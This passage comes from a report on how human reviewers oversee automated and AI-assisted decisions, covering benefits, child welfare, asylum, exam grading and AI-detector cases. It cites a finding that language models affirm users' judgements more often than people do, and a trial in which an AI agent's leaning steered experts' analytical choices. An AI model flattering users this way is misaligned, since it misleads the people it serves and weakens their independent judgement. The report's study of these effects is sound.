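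Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and think the problem is now worse, because agents produce plans, intermediate results and explanations faster than anyone can read them. The supervisor loses the skill to do the work and also loses track of what is happening. They add that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. An officer who joined the hardship fund before the software was introduced could regain old habits with some practice, but one who joined later may have to learn the work from scratch.

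Careless approvals can also reinforce a system's errors, because developers often train systems on human responses. If the fund's company retrained its software on the officers' decisions, each time an officer approved this mistake without thinking, the software would become more likely to count a loan as income.

Most of this argument draws on related fields, and there are few measurements of officials or teachers. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites an observational study of doctors at several centres who had begun to use AI during colonoscopies. Before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in about 28 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in about 22 per cent of patients examined without AI. The study was not randomised,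 so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

### Experts working with language models

The older experiments used scores, grades or one-line recommendations. A language model can also argue for its recommendation. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested how much this matters with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to estimate whether a policy or treatment has an effect. Each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and then recommended continuing or ending a policy. The agent was Claude Code, according to *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), an account of the trial on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude Code.

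The analysis included four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants, who did not know about the coin flips, chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone were enough to predict 82 per cent of the final policy recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

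The agent also had a random leaning on the final recommendation, but its direct effect was 17 percentage points, small enough that it could be due to chance in a sample of this size. Most of the influence seems to have come through the earlier technical choices, which a manager reading the final report would be unlikely to question.

More than half of the participants in Herdagdelen and colleagues' study considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. This is a problem for asking the fund's officers to write a short reason in every case, because an officer could sincerely give a reason that came from the software, and it would look to an auditor like independent judgement.

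Both options were defensible, so the 86 per cent is not a rate of accepting errors. Letting a capable assistant decide such close cases can be sensible, but it risks having every institution that uses the same system decide them the same way. If ten universities bought the same software for their hardship funds, a student with an arguable case might be refused by all ten.

A University of Washington experiment on recruitment has a similar limitation. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that 528 participants each chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled the candidates' race. Participants chose first without AI, and then with suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated these suggestions, basing the bias on their earlier tests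 of three real AI systems. Participants chose fairly evenly without AI or with neutral suggestions. When the AI favoured one racial group, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time.

That is far more compliance than the Joint Research Centre found. One likely reason is that the candidates were equally good, so participants could see no disadvantage in following the AI. The bias only becomes visible over many choices. Both recent experiments suggest that people are easiest to steer when the case gives them little reason to choose either way, which is also when a reviewer is least likely to feel that anything has gone wrong.

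### Why the hotline staff resisted

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a real office where reviewers did much better. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each family. The staff decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. Because of a technical fault, the screen sometimes showed the wrong score, and nobody noticed for some time. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

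The staff used the tool's scores. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it arrived, but shifted towards families with high scores. They also often noticed when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range, so the staff's suspicions were mostly well founded.

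Scores that were too high were harder to overrule. The tool labelled the riskiest calls "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Staff did not follow the label blindly, since they investigated only 66 per cent of all calls that had it, but they still investigated 57 per cent of the calls labelled by mistake. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations.

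*Keeping an Eye on AI* makes error detection depend partly on whether the error is detectable at all, and here the studies differ a lot:

| Reviewers | What they had besides the AI's output | Could they tell that the output was wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotline staff | The call itself, and county records that were correct even when the score was not | Often |
| Human resources and banking staff | The same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI used | Hardly, though they knew it used gender and nationality |
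| Dutch police officers | A map, a short description and their experience | No, since neither location was correct |
| Analysts with a coding agent | The data and their own training | No, since both options were defensible |

The hotline staff could check the score against the county records. They had time to do so, and years of practice at reading the records without a score. They also had some authority, since they could get a mandatory label set aside with a supervisor's consent. At the hardship fund, the bank statement could serve the same purpose as those records, but only if the officer opens it. An officer who sees only the software's summary is in a position closer to that of the bankers.

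The hotline study has two limits. It is retrospective, so the researchers could not vary one condition at a time to see which mattered, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well. If Bainbridge was right, the county's good result depended partly on experience that staff would no longer gain once the software was in use.

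### Do the usual remedies work?

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they have a poor record. In the Dutch police experiment, half of the recommendations came with a simple reason, for example that robbers often flee by motorway, but these reasons had no significant effect on trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system on retired police officers and lay people. The combined version raised the retired officers' trust without improving their decisions, and no version helped people trust the system to the right degree.

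Reviewers need to avoid both stubbornly rejecting recommendations and complacently accepting them, a balance that Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, call appropriate reliance. Explanations can easily lead to complacent acceptance. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that explanations of any kind raised citizens' trust, perhaps because people appreciated the effort. That effect may be welcome in a letter to the public, but it would be concerning in a reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

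De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether the hotline staff benefited from having no explanation. A list of the facts behind the score might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the records. An explanation probably helps most when it directs the reviewer to the evidence, for example by linking to the right page of the bank statement. None of these experiments tested that.

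Warnings look weak as well. Gaudeul and colleagues told everyone who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI the opposite. Both groups followed the advice equally often. No group used the generic AI without a warning, so the study couldn't isolate the warning's effect, but reviewers who took the warning seriously should have relied on that AI less. A university should not expect much from putting "AI can make mistakes" at the top of the officer's screen.

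The evidence suggests that the effect of training depends on what people learn. General expertise gives limited protection, as the 50 causal-inference practitioners show. A short exercise can help a little. In the Washington experiment, bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations with different groups. The hotline staff had long practice at making the same decision from the original records, which is more specific than either general expertise or a short exercise.

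Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test this, but it would be easy to try. The fund could send each officer the results of appeals against their refusals, and occasionally a file in which the software had made a known mistake. More guidance would not solve the whole problem, because the professionals also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

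Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's output has the best rationale, because they cannot anchor on a number they haven't seen. This is one of a group of techniques called cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, found that such techniques reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an office that chooses software by staff preference may well reject those designs.

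Reviewers can also be swayed after committing to a view. In the trial with the coding agent by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the agent's leaning raised the rate at which participants who had already taken a side on an analytical decision switched by 53 percentage points. Neither option was clearly better, so switching was not a mistake, and an officer who has found a loan on page seven has a better reason to hold firm. Still, the university should record the officer's first decision alongside the final one, because otherwise nobody could see how often the software changed the officer's mind, or in which direction.

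Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses in the software, rotating staff between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They based these measures on earlier research on automation and did not test them in an office. The measures also take time, as does having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation, and this uses up much of the time the software was meant to save. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that, in fact-checking, showing people the AI's predictions added negligible benefit over simply automating selected cases.

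The fund could limit the downside by hiding the recommendation only in the files that get a long review. But under its timetable, those are the 12 daily refusals, with 23 minutes each, so the officer could infer the recommendation from the length of the slot. The university could make this harder by adding four randomly chosen grants to the long reviews. Each of the 16 files would then get 18 minutes, and the officer could no longer be sure that a long slot meant a refusal, although three in four still would.

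## How do public offices take away an official's power to disagree?

Few public offices forbid their officials to override a system. More often, the rules allow overrides but the office makes them difficult. Signing a recommendation takes one click, while overriding it takes time the official doesn't have and may bring questions from a manager. Even an official without automation bias may therefore see that a recommendation is wrong and still have a sensible reason to sign it.

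### What it costs to say no

LOTI lists lack of time, lack of skills, financial pressure and performance targets among the organisational factors that can make oversight impossible. Time is the easiest to take away unnoticed. If the university decides that the software has made the work easier and doubles the hardship fund officer's load to 80 files a day, the average time per file falls from nine minutes to four and a half. The officer has the same authority on paper but no longer has time to read an eleven-page bank statement.

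A target for files closed per day also discourages disagreement, because a careful override takes longer than a signature and both count as one closed file. Budget targets can bias review too, because a university manager judged on staying within budget may welcome an officer who overturns approvals and discourage one who overturns refusals.

Many systems ask for a written reason only when the official departs from the recommendation. The form takes a few minutes, but the record it leaves may worry the official more, since a manager can look through the overrides and has no similar list of careless agreements. Suppose the fund's manager examines every override and blames the officer for each one that turns out to be mistaken. A wrongly signed refusal comes to light only if the student appeals, which 5 per cent of them do. Let p be the probability, in the officer's view, that a recommended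 refusal is wrong. Overriding it brings blame with probability 1 − p, and signing it brings blame with probability 0.05p. An officer who wanted only to avoid blame would override if

1 − p < 0.05p, or p > 1/1.05 ≈ 0.95.

This officer would sign a refusal they thought was 90 per cent likely to be wrong. If the manager also checked a random half of the signed refusals, the threshold would fall to about 66 per cent. Most officers care about more than blame, so the real thresholds are probably lower, but the manager can change them considerably without changing the officer's job description.

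An official who suspects an error may also need to explain how the system works before anyone will take the objection seriously, but contracts can let the supplier keep its methods secret. In *AI and the Public Sector*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) puts the number of British public-sector AI contracts at more than 1,500, worth a reported £3.35 billion, and calls for procurement rules that prevent lock-in. A locked-in public body can no longer easily leave its supplier, so it has little leverage to demand an explanation or a correction.

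Finally, responsibility may be split among so many people that no one has to act on an official's objection. The fund's officer can override one refusal caused by a misread loan, but may find that the company treats correcting the error as a request for a new feature, the IT department handles only faults, and the manager handles only staff. According to AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on welfare automation, caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities often change when new systems are introduced. Staff then have to learn the software while working out who is responsible for correcting its mistakes.

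### Poland: clerks who disagreed and signed

From May 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could get. Profile I was for people expected to find work fairly easily. Profile II gave access to the widest range of help. Profile III was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, job centres offered this last group little help in practice.

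The reviewer was the clerk who interviewed the person. The software took eight facts from the registration form, and the clerk entered the answers to sixteen more questions by choosing from lists, including a list of 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. The software gave the answers points and added them into two totals, one for distance from the labour market and one for readiness to return to it. It then compared the weighted result with fixed cut-offs. The clerk saw the answers and the resulting profile, but the ministry kept the formula secret. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, had to go to court before it could publish the scoring rules.

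Clerks could choose a different profile, but early figures cited by AlgorithmWatch show that they did so in just under 1 case in 100. The share later remained below 4 per cent. According to AlgorithmWatch, the main reasons were that staff lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that clerks were critical of the profiling algorithm but still hesitated to overrule it. In a 2016 ministry survey answered by 327 job centres, 44.6 per cent thought profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1 per cent wanted the rules changed (Flaszyńska, 2020, *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*). Offices rather than individual clerks filled in the survey, so it may reflect managers' views. Still, automation bias is a poor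 explanation for why people follow a tool they complain about.

Overriding a profile could not resolve some of the complaints. Almost 88 per cent of the job centres considered the lists of help attached to the profiles unsuitable, and a clerk who rejected one profile could only move the person to another closed list. Clerks also could not change the cut-offs, which the ministry had set so that about 60 per cent of people would be placed in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others. It later changed these targets to 70 and 15 per cent. A clerk could argue that a particular person needed training, but the cut-off that person had fallen below was partly the result of a decision about how to divide the budget.

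Bonuses gave clerks another reason to leave profile III alone. Flaszyńska describes bonuses for job centres that placed many people in work, which poorly paid staff came to regard almost as an extra month's salary. The bonuses drew staff's attention towards clients who were easy to place.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also describe clerks who worked around the system without openly correcting it, which the low override share does not capture. A clerk could, for example, change an answer until the software produced the profile they wanted, without having to justify the change. This may have helped the person being profiled, but it left a false answer on file and gave the ministry no sign that its scoring was wrong.

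In a 2016 application to the Constitutional Tribunal, *Wniosek Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich*, the Polish Human Rights Commissioner objected that the law gave unemployed people no stated way to challenge a profile. Anyone who refused profiling lost their unemployed status for a period, and many people had registered mainly for the health insurance that came with that status. State auditors found that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III. In most of the job centres they inspected, people had trouble understanding some of the questions.

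On 6 June 2018, the Tribunal accepted the lack of a separate appeal, but held that parliament should have specified in the Act which data the job centres could use, instead of leaving this to a minister. In an accompanying order, Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018), the judges added that the law did not settle whether a clerk could correct the computer. Clerks had that power only through the ministry's tools and handbook, which required a detailed justification. The ministry could have rewritten the handbook at any time. The main judgment also summarised evidence from the data protection authority, which had pointed out that nothing in the law ruled out profiling with no human involvement.

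Parliament abolished the profiles in June 2019. The official reasons, published by the Sejm, the lower house, cite both the job centres' survey and the judgment. Job centres kept the questionnaire as an optional aid and added room for people to answer in their own words. They may now offer anyone any form of help in the Act. The reform did little to strengthen the clerk's power to override, but it made that power less necessary because a score no longer ruled out any form of help.

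### The Netherlands: files that arrived without a reason

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud, and sent those with the highest scores to an official. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. They could see the application, ask the parents for contracts and proof of payment, and then confirm, reduce or stop the benefit.

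This left them free to decide but gave them no claim to test. An official who reads "income too high" can check the income, but one who knows only that a file is suspicious has to search until something turns up, as it often does in childcare paperwork. If three in ten families had a missing signature or receipt, officials would find a problem in 30 per cent of the files even if the model picked them at random, and the authority could easily mistake these findings for proof that the model worked.

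The missing reasons also hid discrimination. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. Reviewers could not object to this because they had no way of knowing about it. Amnesty adds that the tax authority was under pressure to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud work, and clearing a family did not help it do so.

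New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation classes sorting applications by risk indicators as a lower-risk regulatory use of AI, because it requires no judgement about a person's suitability. The Dutch experience makes that hard to accept for benefits. The model only chose whom to examine, but being examined was dangerous because the authority read the law as all or nothing. Parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs themselves might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading until October 2019, so an official who found a demand absurd had both the authority's policy and the court against them.

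Many parents got into trouble through a fraud team's investigation of their childcare agency rather than through the model, so better explanations on the reviewer's screen would not have saved them. The tax authority also had competent staff. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, wrote a memo concluding that the authority had wronged parents in one of these investigations and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the advice, and the memo became public only years later. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

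A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. In December 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. Each parent recognised as a victim receives at least €30,000.

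The tax authority stopped using the model in 2020. The law now allows it to reclaim a proportionate amount. Since December 2022, the government has also run a public register of its algorithms. The new reclaim rule probably protects families most, because a reviewer's mistake about a missing receipt now costs them much less. But a second parliamentary inquiry warned in February 2024 that a similar scandal could happen again.

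### Australia: taking the check away

For years Australia's welfare agency compared the income that people reported each fortnight with their annual tax records. When the figures did not match, a compliance officer investigated and, if necessary, obtained payslips from the person or their employer. The work was slow, and officers handled about 20,000 cases a year. The scheme later known as Robodebt started as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. The agency expected it to handle about 783,000 cases in its first full financial year.

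The system sent people letters asking them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or no longer had the payslips, which could be several years old, it spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose the job, and then claim benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The system would spread their A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and treat them as having failed to report A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits.

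A compliance officer who checked the dates of the job would have caught this error quickly. Under the new process, no official had to check the case before the agency demanded the money. That task fell to the person who received the letter, who had none of the agency's powers to obtain records from an employer. The early letters also did not give the number of the dedicated helpline.

Officials did object. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, took detailed concerns to the head of the department in early 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years. The government had already counted on savings of more than A$1 billion, so anyone who accepted the objection would also have had to explain a budget shortfall.

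The department later put staff back into parts of the process, but they still used averaged income, so their presence made little difference to the main fault. An official who must apply an unlawful formula cannot make the resulting debt lawful by correcting typing errors.

In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared a debt based on averaging invalid, with the government's consent. The government stopped raising debts this way and began repaying the money. In 2021, a judge approving a class action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "crude and cruel". In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

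New rules have come more slowly than the money. The Royal Commission asked for a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, and the government opened a consultation on the framework in November 2024. Under a narrower rule that starts on 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes or substantially helps to make. This includes AI-assisted decisions, but a general notice would not have told anyone that their own debt was wrong.

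### Who takes the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and the organisation behind it.

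Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it was shut, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators acted on what they saw and made the accident worse. Investigators put much of the blame on the operators and less on the misleading design.

Dutch officials first accused parents of fraud, and Australian officials accused benefit recipients of hiding income. After the inquiries, the blame moved up to ministers and senior managers. An Australian investigation in 2024 found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former department heads, had broken the service's code of conduct. Nobody can plausibly blame a single clerk for a policy that harmed hundreds of thousands of people, as Robodebt did, so frontline reviewers are perhaps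 more likely to become crumple zones when one error causes a visible accident.

The idea explains more about what officials do before anything has gone wrong. The Polish clerks feared that an override would make them personally responsible for the result, whereas accepting the profile would at least let them blame the ministry's software. This fear changed their decisions, whether or not supervisors would have punished anyone.

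LOTI suggests it may be unfair to make frontline staff liable for checking AI systems, and asks who is liable if the check fails. But freeing staff from all responsibility could lead to more mistakes, because people seem to follow wrong recommendations less often when they have to answer for their decisions. A reasonable compromise is to hold officers responsible for what they control, such as opening the documents and recording what they found, whether they agree with the AI or override it. The head of student support would then answer for the caseload, and the company for the misread loans.

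### Colleagues, developers and the people affected

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people than on one person's interaction with a screen, which is the focus of most remedies. Banks builds on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law comes from networks of interaction. On this view, officers maintain their ability to spot a bad recommendation by discussing cases with others, so the ability does not transfer with them to a new office.

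Banks discusses three relationships in particular:

- With colleagues, an official learns how others read a difficult file. AI can weaken this, because a precise score or a fluent text makes asking someone else seem unnecessary. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did. Users preferred the models that did so, which could make a colleague's criticism harder to take.
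- With developers, officials can help to correct data, monitor the model and explain what the work involves. At the hardship fund, the officer knows what a loan instalment looks like, and the company knows why the software counts it as income. Neither can easily fix the problem alone.
- With the people affected, officials hear facts that no file contains, such as where the €900 came from, if the process includes a moment for it.

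Managers also affect whether officials can disagree, since they set the caseload and decide what happens after an override. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish scheme, lists organisational factors among four groups that shaped oversight, along with policy, professionalism and technology.

Poland also offers some of the best evidence for Banks's view. Job centres in nearly 350 towns and cities used the same software under the same law, yet AlgorithmWatch describes very different practices depending on the local culture. In many offices the computer's result was final. In others it was one part of a wider discussion of the person's situation, and clerks sometimes adjusted the profile to what the person wanted. If oversight depended only on the clerk and the screen, offices should have differed less. But nobody seems to have measured whether the offices that discussed cases more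 also made better decisions, and colleagues can just as easily teach each other to sign without checking.

The relational view also implies that an organisation cutting staff should worry about whether the remaining officers still have colleagues to consult. If the software saved enough time for the hardship fund to go from three officers to one, the remaining officer could have the same training, powers and minutes per file as before. But they would have nobody to ask whether a bank statement looks odd, and no colleague would mention over lunch that they had seen the same mistake that week.

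### Asylum interviews in summary

Generative AI has brought these problems to a new kind of casework. Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has tested one tool that uses a language model to summarise applicants' interview transcripts and another that finds and summarises information about their countries. A caseworker still makes the decision. In an evaluation published in 2025, the department estimated that the first tool saved 23 minutes per case and the second saved 37. It also found that 9 per cent of the interview summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and removed them from the trial.

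The caseworker can do more than the Dutch reviewers could, because the full transcript is available and a good summary points to the relevant passages. The tool also makes no recommendation, so there is no override form to discourage disagreement. Formally, the caseworker has kept all of their authority.

Caseworkers save the 23 minutes largely by reading less of the transcript, so those who read it all to check the summary lose the saving. This does no harm while caseworkers can choose how to use the time, since they can spend it on difficult claims. But once managers raise the number of decisions they expect each week to reflect the saving, caseworkers who check everything fall behind. Caseworkers were under pressure to decide quickly before the software was introduced. In 2024 the borders inspectorate warned in a critical report on asylum casework that the drive to clear the backlog was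 putting the quality of decisions at risk.

If faults appeared in everyday use at the rate found in the trial, a caseworker with five interviews a week would receive a bad summary about every other week. Because the Home Office removed the faulty summaries, its figures cannot show how many caseworkers would have noticed. Omissions would be the hardest faults to spot, as with the eviction letter at the hardship fund. A summary might, for instance, leave out a single sentence about the police coming to the applicant's brother's house.

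New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation expects officials to make decisions they can explain and defend independently of the AI's suggestion, and advises regulators to review how their staff use AI as well as how the system performs. Even an experienced caseworker could not defend a decision in this way after reading only the summary. Responsibility is also harder to assign than when a score is wrong. If a refusal rests on a sentence missing from the summary, only the caseworker took the decision, but the fault might lie with the model's supplier, the team that wrote its instructions, the manager who set the weekly target or the caseworker who trusted the summary.

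## What has gone wrong in schools and universities?

A teacher who reviews an AI's mark may have taught the student for two years, and can notice that a zero doesn't fit the student's other writing. Few caseworkers know an applicant that well. Knowing the student can also bias the mark, because teachers have favourites and want their students to succeed.

Errors in marking are harder to define than errors in a benefits office. The loan instalment at the hardship fund either counts as income or doesn't, but two experienced lecturers can give the same essay 58 and 64 without either being wrong. A university must decide how large a difference counts as an error before it can calculate a catch rate for marks.

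Marking also teaches students how to write, because they will sensibly write to suit the marker. The Austin Chronicle's *making the grade* describes a Texas teacher, Walker, who discourages students from using AI but tells them that AI will grade their state test essays. Walker thinks she scored one practice essay with AI so that students could get feedback from their future "evaluator". If the software rewarded long paragraphs, a reviewer who corrected 50 marks would help those 50 students, but thousands of others would keep practising long paragraphs.

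### England's A-levels, 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report by England's exam regulator, describes the replacement. Teachers estimated the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model then forecast how many students at the school should get each grade, based on the school's past results in the subject and that year's students' results in earlier exams. Students received the forecast grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

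Suppose a teacher gave an A* to the top three of 25 students, but the model forecast only one A*. The top-ranked student kept the A*, and the other two got an A at best, however good their work was. When a school had very few students in a subject, the model relied more on the teachers' grades.

Ofqual had good reasons for adjusting the grades. The teachers' estimates would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7 per cent to 13.9 per cent in a year, and students with strict teachers would have lost out to students with generous ones. Research also suggests that teachers rank students more accurately than they predict grades. But Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reports that the process lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades and raised only 2.26 per cent.

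The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found "limited" human review of individual results before results day. The UK's exam regulators mainly checked totals, including whether gaps between social groups had widened (they had not), and expected appeals to deal with problems in individual results. The statistics regulator thinks the resulting complaints were predictable and that quality assurance should have covered students whose grades fell far below their teachers' estimates. These students would have been easy to list, because 96.4 per cent of A-level grades were within one grade of the estimate. Reviewing the other 3.6 per cent would have caught the most suspicious results, but not the one-grade cuts that can also lose someone a university place.

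Ofqual nevertheless told the ICO that no automated decision-making took place, because teachers and exam board officers were involved, according to Computer Weekly. The law firm Pannone Corporate reports in *A for algorithm or U for unfair?* that Ofqual, in its privacy assessment, counted the teachers' earlier grades and rankings as the human intervention. The teachers' involvement would probably fail the ICO's 2026 draft criteria, because it ended before the model produced anything for them to assess.

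On 17 August, four days after A-level results day, the government gave students their teachers' grades instead. Students kept the model's grade if it was higher, according to a later ICO decision notice. This undid the unfair cuts but also restored the generous estimates that Ofqual had tried to correct.

The teachers had the competence to recognise high achievers at schools with no history of high grades, but they had no authority. Ofqual's model relied on each school's past results, so it mostly couldn't identify these students. Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm* (2020), from the chambers of a barrister in a proposed legal challenge, says the model lowered their grades.

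The International Baccalaureate had made a similar mistake a month earlier. Wang (2024) recounts in *Algorithmic decisions in education governance* that the organisation used an algorithm to grade 170,000 students. Students who objected could pay for its standard appeal or a resit. It didn't disclose how the algorithm worked, so they had little to base an appeal on.

### Accusations from AI detectors

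Reviewers at Australian Catholic University could overrule its AI detector but were poorly placed to judge the detector's output. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reports that internal documents show nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. The university calls these figures "substantially overstated". It says it dismissed around a quarter of all referrals, and immediately dismissed any case in which the Turnitin AI detector was the only evidence. But emails and documents obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

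A nursing student, Madeleine, waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs, and she believes this was part of the reason she missed out on one. The detector attributed 84 per cent of a paramedic student's essay to AI. Staff asked accused students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. Students said the staff they met knew "little" about their degrees, and the university, in a letter, blamed delays on the number of referrals and a staff shortage. The university dropped the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it.

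Clearing a student of misconduct doesn't undo the harm of the accusation. UTS's *students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) describes a survey of students at two Australian universities, 22 of whom had been through a misconduct investigation. The group is small, and the investigations were not only about AI, but such students are hard to find.

### Why a false flag is hard to review

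When plagiarism software matches an essay to an existing text, a reviewer can compare the two. An AI detector gives the reviewer a percentage and some highlighting, but no original to compare. When the paramedic student asked for further evidence, the university sent the same essay without the highlighting. Reviewers of AI detection results are in much the same position as the Dutch officials who received childcare files without being told why the model had selected them.

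Reading the essay closely may not help, because honest students also write plain, regular prose, especially about routine facts. One student complained online about being accused over a sentence giving a patient's heart rate, and asked how else anyone could write it. A reviewer who anchors on "84 per cent" may also find ordinary sentences suspicious.

Evidence from outside the text is more useful, such as saved drafts or a conversation about the argument. But an honest student may have kept no drafts, or may be too frightened to explain their essay well. Yao (2026), in *What Does the Credential Still Certify?*, recommends that a teacher who has doubts first arrange a conversation, check the evidence or ask for a revision, rather than automatically accusing the student. Yao also points out that even a perfect detector couldn't show whether the student had used AI in an acceptable way. That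 depends on what the assignment was meant to test, which a lecturer in the subject can judge much better than a central misconduct office.

If a panel wrongly convicts a student and the student stops protesting, the case looks the same as a correct conviction, so the panel never learns of its mistake.

### How many accusations would be false?

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, and students broke the rules by using AI to write 200 of them. A detector flags 80 per cent of those, or 160 essays. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,800, which adds 98. So 98 of the 258 flagged essays, or 38 per cent, are by students who did nothing wrong.

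More generally, let b be the share of essays that break the rules, d the share of those that the detector flags, and f the false-positive rate, the share of honest essays that it flags. The share of flags that are false is

f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + db).

With d at 80 per cent, 10,000 essays give these results:

| Essays that break the rules | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
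| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 10% | 4% | 800 | 360 | 31% |
| 2% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 38% |
| 2% | 4% | 160 | 392 | 71% |

A false-positive rate of 1 per cent doesn't mean that a flagged student is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, because that likelihood also depends on how many students cheat. When fewer students cheat, a larger share of those flagged are innocent.

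Nobody knows which row describes a real university. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports Turnitin's figure that 10 per cent of recent Australian submissions contained more than 80 per cent AI-written text. That seems to favour the upper rows, but the figure includes essays for which lecturers allowed AI and comes from a detector. In the bottom row, the detector flags 552 essays, so a university that trusted it would estimate cheating at 5.5 per cent when the true share was 2 per cent.

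The risk also adds up over a degree. If errors are independent, a student who submits 24 honest essays, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false flag, has a 21 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99²⁴). The errors probably aren't independent. If a student's natural style sets off the detector, fewer students will face accusations but some will face several, and a panel might treat the earlier flags as evidence against them.

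### The zero that should have been a six

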